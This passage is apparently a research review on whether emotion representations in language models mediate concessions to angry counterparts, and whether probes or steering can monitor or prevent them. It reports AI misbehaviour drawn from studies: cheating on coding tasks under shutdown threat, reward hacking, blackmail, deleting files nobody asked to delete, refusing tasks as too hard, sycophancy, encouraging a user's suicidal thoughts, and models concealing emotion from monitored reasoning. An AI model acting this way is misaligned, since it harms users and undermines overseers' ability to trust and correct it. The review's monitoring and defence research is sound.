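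Patching can also produce an effect that doesn't occur in normal processing. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises from 0 to 1 when the buyer is angry, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the price if it changed, but it stays at 0 for every buyer. An experimenter who patches along the direction halfway between them moves a neutral activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The price falls because the second number has changed. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the direction carries anger's effect to the price, when anger doesn't change the second number in ordinary sales.

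*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and a way to check for it, which is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second number, which is 0 in both runs, so patching no longer has an effect. If the effect had survived, that would have been evidence that the model uses the direction. Researchers have since disputed how to interpret one of the original cases.

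*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) raises a related concern, using movie reviews and a small Qwen model that had to choose between "terrible" and "great". Patching in one learned direction, just before the output, moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole review. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. For example, if patching a whole activation adds $8 to the seller's cut and patching the anger direction alone adds $12, the rest of the activation must take away about $4.

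Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training, which optimized the direction to move the answer as far as possible. When they instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers who want to know whether anger lowers a price should therefore avoid training their anger vector on prices. They should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, since that patch involves no learning.

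### Steering that works by another route

Shih and colleagues also tested steering on those two tasks, translating English into Spanish and putting verbs into the past tense. Their vectors produced 82% of the effect of the all-layer patch in a Llama model and 54% in a Qwen model. But the Llama vector was 26 times as large as the typical difference between the activations of a run that did the task and one that didn't, and the Qwen vector was 77 times as large. When scaled down to that typical size, both vectors had almost no effect. The steering had changed the answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it, at least at that layer.

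In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note from November 2026, Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. These results are counterexamples to the usual assumption that doubling a vector produces more of the same effect and that adding two vectors combines their meanings. An anger vector that makes a seller apologetic at one strength could in principle do something quite different at another.

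The evidence on emotion itself is less clear. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an informal study by a single author, gave Google's small Gemma-2-2B model a coding task after seven failed attempts and threatened it with shutdown. In 26% of unsteered runs, the model cheated by setting a variable that falsely marked the task as solved. Steering toward "calm" and "confident" raised this to 44%, and steering away from them lowered it to 4%.

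The author also trained probes to predict cheating from the activations in the model's replies, then suppressed the directions the probes found. Cheating hardly changed. The average change was about zero according to one judge model and a drop of 9 points according to another. Most of that drop came from one condition.

The suppressed directions came from the cheating probes, not the emotion vectors, and the author suppressed them at a later layer than the one used for steering, so the result doesn't show that emotion vectors can raise cheating but not lower it. Nobody tested removing "calm" or "confident". The result does show that a direction can predict behaviour well without giving much control over it. One set of probes, applied before the reply began, predicted cheating well within familiar conditions (0.80 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), but the same kind of probe did no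 better than guessing on conditions held out of training. It had apparently learned to recognise the experimental condition, and some conditions involved more cheating than others. An anger probe trained only on complaints about late deliveries could likewise learn to recognise the complaints rather than the anger.

The study has serious weaknesses. The two judge models agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating. Under the same judge, the unsteered cheating rate on the first task was 26% in the main experiment and 80% in the suppression experiment. LessWrong, the forum where the author submitted the study, automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written work. Even if the steering result is correct, it doesn't generalize to the second task, where steering reduced cheating from 46% to 8% in one direction and to 0% in the other.

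Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion vectors in two small Qwen models that labeled tweets as positive or negative. Probes using only eight emotion readings classified about 90% of the tweets correctly. Removing the space spanned by the eight vectors lowered the models' own accuracy by more than 9 points, while removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than 1 point.

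That comparison was uneven, because removing the emotion space changed the activations far more than the random removal did. The researchers therefore scaled down the emotion removal until the two changes were the same size. The extra loss from removing emotion then shrank to 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On a second dataset, of movie reviews, it was about 0.6 points in both models and no longer statistically reliable.

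The matched comparison probably understates how much the models rely on these directions, because it removed only part of the emotion component: about 40% in the smaller model and about 20% in the larger, judging by the average size of the changes. A fairer test would remove the whole emotion component and make the random removal larger to match. The causal effect is hard to determine even though the probe is 90% accurate.

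### What linear methods have in their favour

The best evidence that emotion vectors are still useful comes from Claude. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered it with 35 emotion vectors, the vectors that had best tracked its preferences without steering also shifted them the most (r = 0.85). There would be little reason to expect this pattern if steering worked only by brute force.

The 35 results aren't entirely independent, because many emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. A single pleasantness direction that affected preferences could produce much of the pattern. That would be good evidence that pleasantness matters, but weaker evidence about anger in particular.

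*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a measure of how cleanly a concept separates along a line in one model's output predicts how well steering works in other models, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.88. But in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model in Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering succeeded even though the answer couldn't be read at any layer with the model's own output step. Failing to read a representation therefore doesn't prove that it is absent.

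Shih and colleagues also report a clear case of a linear edit having its intended effect. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal record of the current state without changing the written text. The model's next step followed the edited record 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had given the model a state to work from and not just an answer.

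A similar test would work for a represented emotion. If a model uses a representation of the buyer's anger, changing it should affect every reply that depends on that anger. With the represented anger strengthened, a model acting as the seller might offer a lower price when asked for its best offer, and advise waiting a day when a colleague asks whether to phone the buyer now. A vector that pushed every reply toward smaller numbers would also lower the price but wouldn't produce the advice to wait, so a test of price alone couldn't tell the two apart.

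One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to behave strangely, whereas emotion vectors are plain averages over stories or dialogues. Hewitt anticipates this. He sees no reason to call averages natural, says they steer less well than trained vectors, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural". Tanyel and Ayvaz's distinction offers part of an answer. An average over angry dialogues can't have exploited a quirk in how the model sets prices, because it was computed without any prices. That removes one way of being misled, though it doesn't prove that the model uses the direction. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may really be linear, but he objects to relying on this.

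An emotion vector is therefore a reasonable first candidate for the mediator, but it may not be the right one. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that current work relies mainly on linear mediators and calls for better ones. If patching along a vector leaves the price unchanged, the buyer's anger might still affect the price through a representation that no single direction captures.

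### Other explanations for the same concession

If an angry buyer reliably gets a larger price cut, the seller may have inferred that the buyer can't pay much, a sensible inference that requires no special role for emotion. TERMS-Bench separates a counterpart's tone from its offers and has the tested model state its estimate of the counterpart's limit and stance every turn. This shows whether an angry tone changes the stated estimate, but that estimate may not be what set the price.

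A cleaner test is to tell the seller the buyer's limit so that it doesn't have to guess. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) does this in one version of its bargaining game, where each agent's instructions state the other agent's limit. If an angry buyer still gets larger concessions than a calm one when the seller knows both buyers' limits, an inference about the limit can't be the whole explanation.

Even if models made such an inference, they might not use it well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side valued. The agents represented this accurately in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably get them better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. A model could similarly conclude that an angry buyer has a low limit and then fail to act on that conclusion.

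This explanation can also overlap with mediation. The seller might represent the buyer as angry, infer a low limit from that, and cut the price. The anger representation would then carry the effect through that inference. If so, patching out the representation should raise both the seller's estimate of the limit and its price.

Another possibility is that the model copies what people do in dialogues. Its training text presumably contains many complaints followed by an apology and a discount, so the wording of a complaint might be enough to prompt a discount. To test this, researchers could express anger in ways that have no customary reply. For example, a shop's notes could explain that customers leave a red card when they are furious and a green one when they are content. The buyer's message would then say only "red card" or "green card" beside the same offer. A model that represents the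 buyer as angry could still concede more after "red card", but one that only continues familiar exchanges would have little basis for doing so.

Particular words could also cause the concession. Angry messages contain insults, deadlines and threats to leave, and they lack "please" and "thank you". Experiments can test for this by varying each feature separately. One buyer could be furious but committed ("This is outrageous, and I'm still buying it today"), and another pleasant but about to leave ("Thanks so much, I'll try the shop next door"). The messages should also be matched for length. In EmoDistill, Long and colleagues gave every emotion prompt the same three-sentence structure and kept the other side neutral, so that differences between emotions couldn't come from longer or more elaborate instructions.

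| Explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The seller infers a low limit | State the buyer's limit | Anger still increases the cut |
| The seller expects the buyer to leave | Separate the tone from the threat | A furious but committed buyer gets more than a calm, committed one |
| The seller copies familiar exchanges | Signal the anger in an unfamiliar way | The red card works as well as an angry rant |
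| The seller responds to rude or polite words | Keep the words and change their target | "You're useless" gets more than "I'm useless" |

The last comparison borrows the method of Tagliabue and colleagues, who redirected users' insults at the users themselves. But a user who calls himself useless may sound sad, and a model might make concessions in response to sadness too. No single control settles the question, so it makes sense to use several in the same experiment.

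### An experiment that could settle it

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have patched or removed a model's representation of its counterpart's emotion and measured the effect on a concession. The closest is the Craigslist experiment by Chebrolu and colleagues, who used an estimate of patching to decide where to steer a buyer's bargaining style. In emotional conversations, they found the important activations mostly at the last 15 tokens of the prompt. In negotiation, the important activations formed three clusters spread across the whole prompt, so patching only the final token could miss most of the effect.

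The buyer should follow a fixed script of offers, as in the 2004 experiment with phone sellers, so that nothing the seller says can change the next offer. Each script would come in neutral, angry, sad and friendly versions with the same facts, and human raters would check that the versions differ in little besides tone. Half the sellers would know the buyer's limit. For the main measurement, every reply would begin with the same words up to the dollar sign, and the researchers would calculate the average price from the probability the model assigns to each price. They would then repeat the test, letting the model write its replies freely.

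The anger vector should represent the other speaker's emotion and come from dialogues that aren't about prices. The researchers would patch its reading from the neutral run into the angry run, and vice versa, at every layer from the one where the reading first appears, then check that the patched values had persisted. They would do the same with the seller's own "sorry" and "docile" readings, which overlap with the other-speaker anger vector in Claude.

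Ablation is a useful additional test, but it tests something slightly different because it sets the reading to zero, which may not be neutral. If a neutral buyer produces a reading of 3 and an angry one produces 8, ablation leaves the seller with a reading of 0, which no normal buyer produces. An ablation can also fail because of the method. *Centered Ablation* (2026) describes removals at the last layer that either do too little or make the output collapse, and tests a correction on happy, sad, angry and afraid.

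Random directions are an essential control, given how much they moved decisions in the games that Lin and colleagues studied. They should change the activations by the same amount as the emotion patch does, and there should be many of them (Khan and colleagues used 50). But random directions alone are too weak a comparison. In the Qwen model that Shih and colleagues tested, a random direction had an effect of 0.18, while three other comparison directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than the 0.54 from the intended vector. Two of the three came from the model's own activations on the same task, but the third was a steering vector for a different task. A negotiation study should therefore also patch readings for things like formality, or for an emotion the buyer isn't expressing.

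The experiment needs several models from different companies, and no single steering strength will work for all of them. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models at similar relative strengths, and the change in the "happy" reading ranged from 16 to 7,591. Each model's difference between angry and neutral conversations is a better unit for steering strength.

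It also needs enough conversations. If prices in the invented sale have a standard deviation of $10, the usual rule of thumb gives about 100 conversations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the $4 indirect effect. Detecting the $1 effect that appears only when the angry message and the angry reading occur together takes about 3,100 per condition. Using the same scripts in every condition would lower both numbers.

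| Removing the anger reading from the angry run | Adding it to the neutral run | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cut shrinks | Cut grows | The representation carries part of the effect |
| No change | Cut grows | The representation can lower the price, but angry buyers get their concession another way |
| Cut shrinks | No change | The seller needs the representation, but only together with something else in the message |
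| No change | No change | The effect runs elsewhere, or the vector misses the representation |

All of these interpretations assume that the matched control directions barely change the price. The second row would also fit a seller in which another part of the model compensates for the missing reading. The last row would be the hardest to interpret. If patching the whole activation at the same places changes the price, the information is there but the vector doesn't capture it. If the price still doesn't change, the researchers have probably been patching the wrong tokens or layers.

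## Can internal emotion readings warn that an agent is being pressured?

An alarm can be useful even if the emotion representation it reads doesn't cause the concession, as long as the reading is higher, reliably enough, in negotiations that are going wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the emotion vectors while the model runs. A strong reading for an emotion such as desperation or anger would trigger extra checks on the output, human review, or a step to calm the model's internal state. They offer this as a possibility and report no test of it.

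### Two things to detect

A company might want to know whether a buyer is putting emotional pressure on its agent, or whether the pressure is affecting the agent, and these need separate alarms. A monitor could look for the pressure by applying a present-speaker anger vector to the buyer's messages. It could look for the effect by measuring the "desperate", "sorry" or "docile" vectors while the agent writes its reply.

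| | Agent's readings normal | Agent's readings extreme |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer calm** | Probably an ordinary sale | Something else may be wrong, such as a failing task |
| **Buyer furious or distressed** | The pressure may be having no effect | The pressure may be affecting the agent |

The agent's readings can be extreme for reasons unrelated to the counterpart. In transcripts from Claude's training, the "panicked" vector became active when a program Claude was operating got stuck, and the "angry" vector became active while Claude refused to help design features that would addict children. An alarm based on the "angry" vector might therefore flag a seller that is sticking to its rules.

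The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, gives an idea of how often this would happen. It reports that earlier Claude models expressed negative emotion in 1.7% of the Claude.ai conversations analysed. In 97% of those cases, the model had failed at a task and the user had criticised it, while 8.6% contained strong abusive language. So in 10,000 conversations, about 170 would contain negative emotion from the model, but only about 15 of those would also contain an abusive user.

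It also isn't obvious which emotions the second alarm should be set to detect. Anthropic studied coding sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Just before these actions, readings were higher than usual for pleasant emotions and lower for unpleasant ones. Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering toward frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, warmth and calm increased sycophancy. An alarm set to detect desperation and anger would miss an agent that gives away a refund when its readings for pleasant emotions are high.

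### Desperation without visible signs

The main evidence for reading activations comes from the reward-hacking experiment. Steering Claude toward "desperate" increased cheating, but the published example showed no visible emotion. Searching its text for desperate language would have found nothing. A probe would have given a high reading, though only because the researchers had added the vector themselves.

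Claude's program checked only ten points in a list before applying its shortcut formula. Although the emotion wasn't visible, a reviewer looking for shortcuts could have found this cheating without knowing anything about Claude's emotion vectors.

Steering also gives probes an advantage over text monitors that they lack in ordinary conversations. In an ordinary conversation, the model computes its activations from the text. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an ideal monitor with all the information the model had, including its instructions, could therefore predict the model's behaviour at least as well as a monitor that saw only the activations. A steering vector comes from outside the conversation, so even an ideal monitor might find no trace of it in the text. Real text classifiers are far from ideal, and a probe may still be more accurate or need less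 compute, but testing on the steered transcript can't establish either advantage.

Without steering, desperation often appears in the text. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview used a tool that returned no output. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while the "desperate" reading built up over 847 attempts, and the model wrote the comment "This is getting desperate" in its code. In another session, it tried to prove an inequality that had no proof and wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" while the "desperate" reading was high. A text classifier could have caught the signs of desperation in both sessions.

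Probe readings sometimes disagree with the emotion expressed in a model's text. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own situation, then compared probe readings with a judge model's ratings of the emotion in each answer. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, so even for valence the two measures shared only about a fifth of their variation. Some answers had high probe readings for unpleasant emotions but low ratings from the judge, mostly where the model described an emotion without expressing it. These results don't show which measure would better predict a bad decision, which Anthropic didn't test.

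The argument for probes is stronger if models learn to keep emotion out of their writing, because a company that relied on an agent's wording would then need another source of information. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

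### Why not ask the agent?

The simplest monitor, asking the agent a question such as "Is this buyer upsetting you?", may be unreliable. The models in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* rarely reported the pain, sadness or fear that the experimenter had added by steering. The largest, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, never named the added pain in 2,880 steered trials.

The models still had the information they needed when they failed to name the added state. As they began their reports, a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the models had only the text they had written under steering. After a small amount of extra training, the models named the added state correctly on every test task.

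The state also affected what the models did. When the large Qwen model could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials when steered with the pain direction and never without steering. In a similar set of choices, it often deleted the user's files or photographs, but it never named pain in the 1,212 reports it gave afterward. An agent's statement that nothing is wrong is therefore poor evidence that its decisions are unaffected.

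When the steering continued during the question, the models named sadness or fear more often about themselves than about a neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 percentage points. An unsteered copy of the model was much better at recognising the emotions when shown the steered answers as someone else's writing. At the higher of two steering strengths, it recognised fear in 62% to 78% of fear-steered answers. An emotion can therefore show in a model's text even when the model doesn't report it, so a second model reading the agent's messages may be more useful than the agent's own account.

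These states were artificial, the models were fairly small, and the questions were about the model's own state. An agent might still describe a buyer's anger accurately, since it can read the anger in his message.

### How Anthropic has used emotion probes

Anthropic uses emotion probes in its system cards to investigate misbehaviour and assess the possible welfare of models. The system closest to the proposed monitor is one that Anthropic ran while training Mythos Preview. It used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of emotion vectors, and covered concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest reading was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying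 groups.

One flagged transcript came from a task that required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active while it planned this. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions. The feature's activation led reviewers to a decision worth examining, but a second filter and a person had to confirm that it was. Anthropic doesn't report what share of flags proved useful.

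In live use, Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's apparent emotion with language models that read the text. These monitors missed cases in which Mythos Preview called a task too difficult and refused to continue. Anthropic learned about those cases from users, and doesn't say whether an emotion probe would have caught them.

Probe readings can also shift with the wording of a prompt. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a discussion of the card for the later Mythos 5, notes that the model's readings were higher for joy and tranquillity and lower for sadness and fear when a question began by introducing Anthropic's welfare team. A buyer might likewise lower an agent's fear reading by opening with a friendly sentence, even if his later demands were just as unreasonable.

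### Cheap probes and slower readers

Companies already use activation probes on live traffic, though for a different purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Because Gemini has already computed the activations, the best probes cost over 10,000 times less than a classifier that runs a separate language model on the text. They were about as accurate as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

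Combining the probe with a language model produced a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe classified the cases where its score was very high or very low, and the language model read only the uncertain ones, which were 8% of the total. At that rate, a company with 10,000 negotiations would pay for the language model to read about 800.

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. One reason is that averaging dilutes a brief signal. If 20 tokens of threats score 10 each and the other 1,980 tokens of a negotiation score 0, the average is 0.1. Their improved probes use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring stretch of about ten tokens, which would also suit emotion readings that change from phrase to phrase. Conversations with several turns remained difficult, and the new designs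 did little to stop attackers who kept changing their wording, as a buyer who wants a discount could also do.

A text classifier has more time than a probe to process the whole exchange. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that a classifier can check a complete reply before the user sees it, but adds cost and delay, whereas a probe can score every token as the model writes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) offers software for running probes in two ways. A probe can run as part of the generation process and stop the reply before the next token, which in a negotiation could be the price. It can also run alongside the process without slowing the reply, but the warning may come after the agent has made its offer.

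A text classifier is the obvious choice for detecting the buyer's pressure, because the pressure is in his messages. It can also detect contradictions, such as a buyer saying he has lost his job an hour after saying he had just been promoted. An emotion probe would give much the same reading whether or not the story was true. The probe would probably be faster and cheaper to run, and it might also pick up responses in the agent that aren't obvious from the text. The production results concern cyberattacks, so they don't show how well either method would detect emotional pressure.

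### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 negotiations involve emotional manipulation. A probe catches 90% of them and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. The company then receives:

true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of alarms that are true = 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15%

A reviewer who read the 585 negotiations flagged by the probe would find 90 cases of manipulation. The probe is useful for this, because finding as many without it would require reading about 9,000 negotiations chosen at random. But if a company automatically rejected every flagged buyer, about 85% of its rejections would be mistaken.

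Even these error rates may be optimistic. Gao tested monitors that combined activations with text on two other safety tasks, recognising high-stakes messages and predicting refusals. At a setting meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitors caught 64% of cases on one task and 72% on the other. If a monitor caught 64% of cases in the example, only 11% of its alarms would be true.

In a third test, an activation monitor had to predict whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a document the agent had read. The monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful attempt above a harmless one 92% of the time, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt. This can happen if a small group of harmless cases gets the highest scores. Gao considers the test slightly too small to support firm conclusions, but a monitor that usually ranks harmful attempts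 above harmless ones can clearly still fail as an alarm.

Repeated readings make false alarms more common. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten messages, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one in a harmless negotiation is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The example would then produce almost 4,000 false alarms, and only 2% to 3% of all alarms would be true. In practice, readings from the same conversation are related, so the increase would probably be smaller. The company still has to set the threshold for the whole negotiation rather than for a single message.

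### Genuine distress and unjustified concessions

The example so far assumes that false alarms fall evenly on honest buyers. An emotion probe would concentrate them on honest buyers who really are upset. Anthropic found strong readings for negative emotions in Mythos Preview and other models when users were distressed, but such a reading does not show that the user is lying.

Suppose that 500 of the 9,900 honest buyers are genuinely distressed and the probe flags 80% of them, along with 5% of the rest. Distressed buyers then cause 400 false alarms and the other honest buyers cause 470. Only 9% of the 960 alarms are now true, and the company flags more than four distressed people for every manipulator it catches. Raising the threshold may not help, because a person whose father has just died could easily produce a stronger reading than someone inventing the same story. The probe might also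 miss a manipulator who is friendly.

Detecting concessions that nothing in the conversation justifies would be more useful. The company loses nothing if a buyer shouts and the agent keeps its price, but someone should probably review the sale if the agent drops from $185 to $165 when the buyer has neither offered more money nor mentioned a new fault. The monitor could check refund decisions against the company's policy, and facts, such as whether a frame measures 54 cm, against the catalogue. It would then have to distinguish correction from manipulation, which is difficult but doesn't require guessing whether the buyer is sincere.

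The base rate would still matter. If 100 negotiations contained an unjustified concession and the monitor had the same error rates as before, only 15% of its alarms would be true. But company records settle many of these cases, so a much lower false-alarm rate seems possible. At 0.5%, the monitor would raise about 50 false alarms and 90 true ones, so 64% of its alarms would be true. Each true alarm would also identify a decision the company may be able to correct.

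Emotion readings could then help decide which concessions a person reviews first. They shouldn't decide which ones the monitor checks, since a calm buyer who cites an invented policy can also get an unjustified refund.

### What a validation study must report

Gao lists eight things that researchers need to specify before they can claim that a probe works as an alarm. For a negotiation monitor, they might look like this:

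| Item | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Target | Pressure from the counterpart, the agent's response to it, or an unjustified concession |
| Available information | The messages, instructions and written reasoning that a text classifier would also see |
| Separation of data | No customer or script in both the training and test sets |
| Timing | Whether the alarm comes before the agent sends its price |
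| Unit | A whole negotiation, with all its readings |
| Comparison | A good text classifier with the same information |
| Threshold | How the researchers set it, using negotiations outside the test |
| Cost | Delay, reviewers' time and the effect on people wrongly flagged |

Researchers need enough harmless negotiations to set the threshold. Suppose they set it at the highest score among n independent harmless negotiations and want to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Then 0.95ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so they need at least 59 negotiations. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, with the same confidence, they need at least 299. Ten messages from one angry customer don't count as ten independent negotiations.

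Researchers also have to check the false-alarm rate on new data. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20%. A probe trained on bicycle sales could have a similar problem with medical bills, or after the company updates its model.

The test should use emotion that arises from the conversation rather than from steering, and it should include honest people who are angry or distressed as well as manipulators who are friendly. The study should report detection and false-alarm rates for each group, and the share of alarms that would be correct at a realistic rate of manipulation. To show that reading activations is worthwhile, it should also report how many unjustified concessions the probe catches that the text classifier misses when both produce the same number of false alarms.

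## Can interventions stop an agent from conceding to emotional pressure?

A company that wants its agent to hold a price against an angry buyer can edit the agent's activations, have it review its reasoning, train it further, or take part of the decision away from it. Researchers have tested versions of all four, but mostly in settings that lacked either an emotional counterpart or a negotiation.

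| Defence | What it changes | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, capping or ablation | The agent's activations | Blackmail, coding tasks, conversations with distressed users |
| Audit of the reasoning | Decisions that look affected by emotion | Economic games with steered models |
| Further training | The model itself | Unsolvable puzzles with negative feedback |
| Limits in code | Which offers take effect | Negotiations with difficult buyers |
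| Pricing without the messages | The information behind the price | Negotiations with the counterpart's words removed |
| Human approval | Who grants exceptions | Negotiations with a simulated approver |

Only the last three are based on tests in conversations about a price or a claim, so applying the others to a seller or a refund agent is extrapolation.

### Steering, capping and ablation

Steering shifts a reading by the same amount at every token. Capping sets a maximum, τ, and changes only the readings above it:

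new x = x − max(0, x · v − τ) v

Suppose a seller's reading on the "sorry" vector is 3 with a polite buyer and 9 with a furious one. Ablation would set both readings to zero.

| | Polite buyer | Furious buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 9 |
| Steering by −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Cap at 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |

The cap affects the furious buyer's sale in the same way as steering, but does not change the polite buyer's sale. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used caps to stop a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from cheating on impossible coding tasks. They computed a direction from passages in which the model decided to cheat and passages in which it declined. Their interventions reduced cheating significantly without a comparable loss of coherence or ability, and capping disturbed the activations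 less than constant steering did. A written list of principles against cheating also worked, so a shop should probably try clear instructions first. However, Meek and colleagues expect instructions to weaken in long conversations.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with upset people in *The Assistant Axis*. They found a direction in models' internal activations that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often moved models away from that persona, and in one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping activations along this direction within their normal range reduced harmful and bizarre replies without degrading the models' capabilities. However, none of these users asked for money, and an agent could grant an improper refund while still sounding like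 its usual assistant persona.

Ablation is the bluntest of the three, and it's hard to tell whether it has worked. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply lowered a model's emotion reading, but switching off as many as 128 lowered it little further. A lower reading doesn't show that decisions have changed. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain direction, most models answered hostile messages much as before, and the researchers note that pain might affect behaviour through channels the model already keeps out of its text. The size of the drop also depends on the method, as removing a different direction at each layer lowered their pain reading by only about 40%.

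An agent without a working anger representation might also fail to detect that a customer is angry, which would make it worse at handling complaints. *Centered Ablation* checks for a related side effect by measuring how often removing one emotion changes the model's predictions on stories about other emotions.

All three methods can damage abilities unrelated to emotion. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the steering that changed a behaviour most while lowering scores on chosen capability tests by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Some interventions within these limits still harmed abilities that the tests didn't cover. A shop that tested only its agent's arithmetic could therefore miss that the agent had become worse at reading warranties.

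### Why calm is not a safe default

Steering Claude toward "calm" stopped it from blackmailing anyone but made it more sycophantic. A refund agent rarely has a chance to blackmail anyone, but it often deals with customers who are wrong. Steering it toward calm could make it agree with them more often, which is already its most common mistake.

Removing unpleasant emotions also has risks. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude away from "nervous" increased blackmail. The unsteered model usually showed some ethical concern even when it went ahead with blackmail, whereas the steered model was confident and had few reservations. In the early version of Mythos Preview, steering toward "peaceful" likewise made destructive actions more common. The "nervous" representation seems to accompany checking whether an action is acceptable, which a company would want its agent to do before granting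 an exception.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training aim for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who disagrees honestly but warmly. Steering along one vector at a time didn't produce that profile in Claude, which became harsher as it became less sycophantic.

### Auditing the agent's reasoning

Lin and colleagues, whose emotion vectors changed small models' decisions in economic games, also tried to reduce those changes with a method that doesn't modify the activations. A simple classifier uses the individual words in the model's reasoning to estimate whether emotion has affected the decision. If the estimate is above a threshold, the model gets a second prompt to reflect. Otherwise, its decision stands. When given a random pair of decisions, one affected by emotion and one not, the classifier ranked the affected one higher 81% of the time.

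The table shows the average shift in decisions as a share of the possible range. The last column comes from the main experiment, where the same models also played without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning, no audit | Reasoning with audit | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.283 | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Phi-4 4B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.297 | 0.284 | 0.203 |
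| Qwen3 4B | 0.239 | 0.221 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.237 | 0.228 |

The audit reduced the shift by only 4% to 9%, and answering without reasoning reduced it more in all five models. But answering without reasoning has drawbacks. Reasoning helps with harder decisions, and in Phi-4 the shifts that remained without it looked more like human emotional reactions.

It's also unclear whether the audit targets emotion. Agreement with the direction expected of people changed by at most 0.003, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the audit reduces shifts evenly in all directions. Random vectors moved decisions in these games about as much as emotion vectors did, so the reflection prompt may just make the model's unstable decisions slightly more stable. Sending the same number of randomly chosen decisions for reflection would test this.

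The classifier also has a problem in negotiations because it relies on words that reveal emotion, and Claude's reasoning can stay methodical while a "desperate" vector changes the model's behavior.

### Training a calmer model

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles, repeatedly told them they were wrong, and had a judge model score the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma 3 27B showed the most frustration, and some of its replies ended in rows of crying emojis.

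Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and reassuring it after every rejection lowered its average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. The researchers then used the calm replies as training data, with the reassurance removed.

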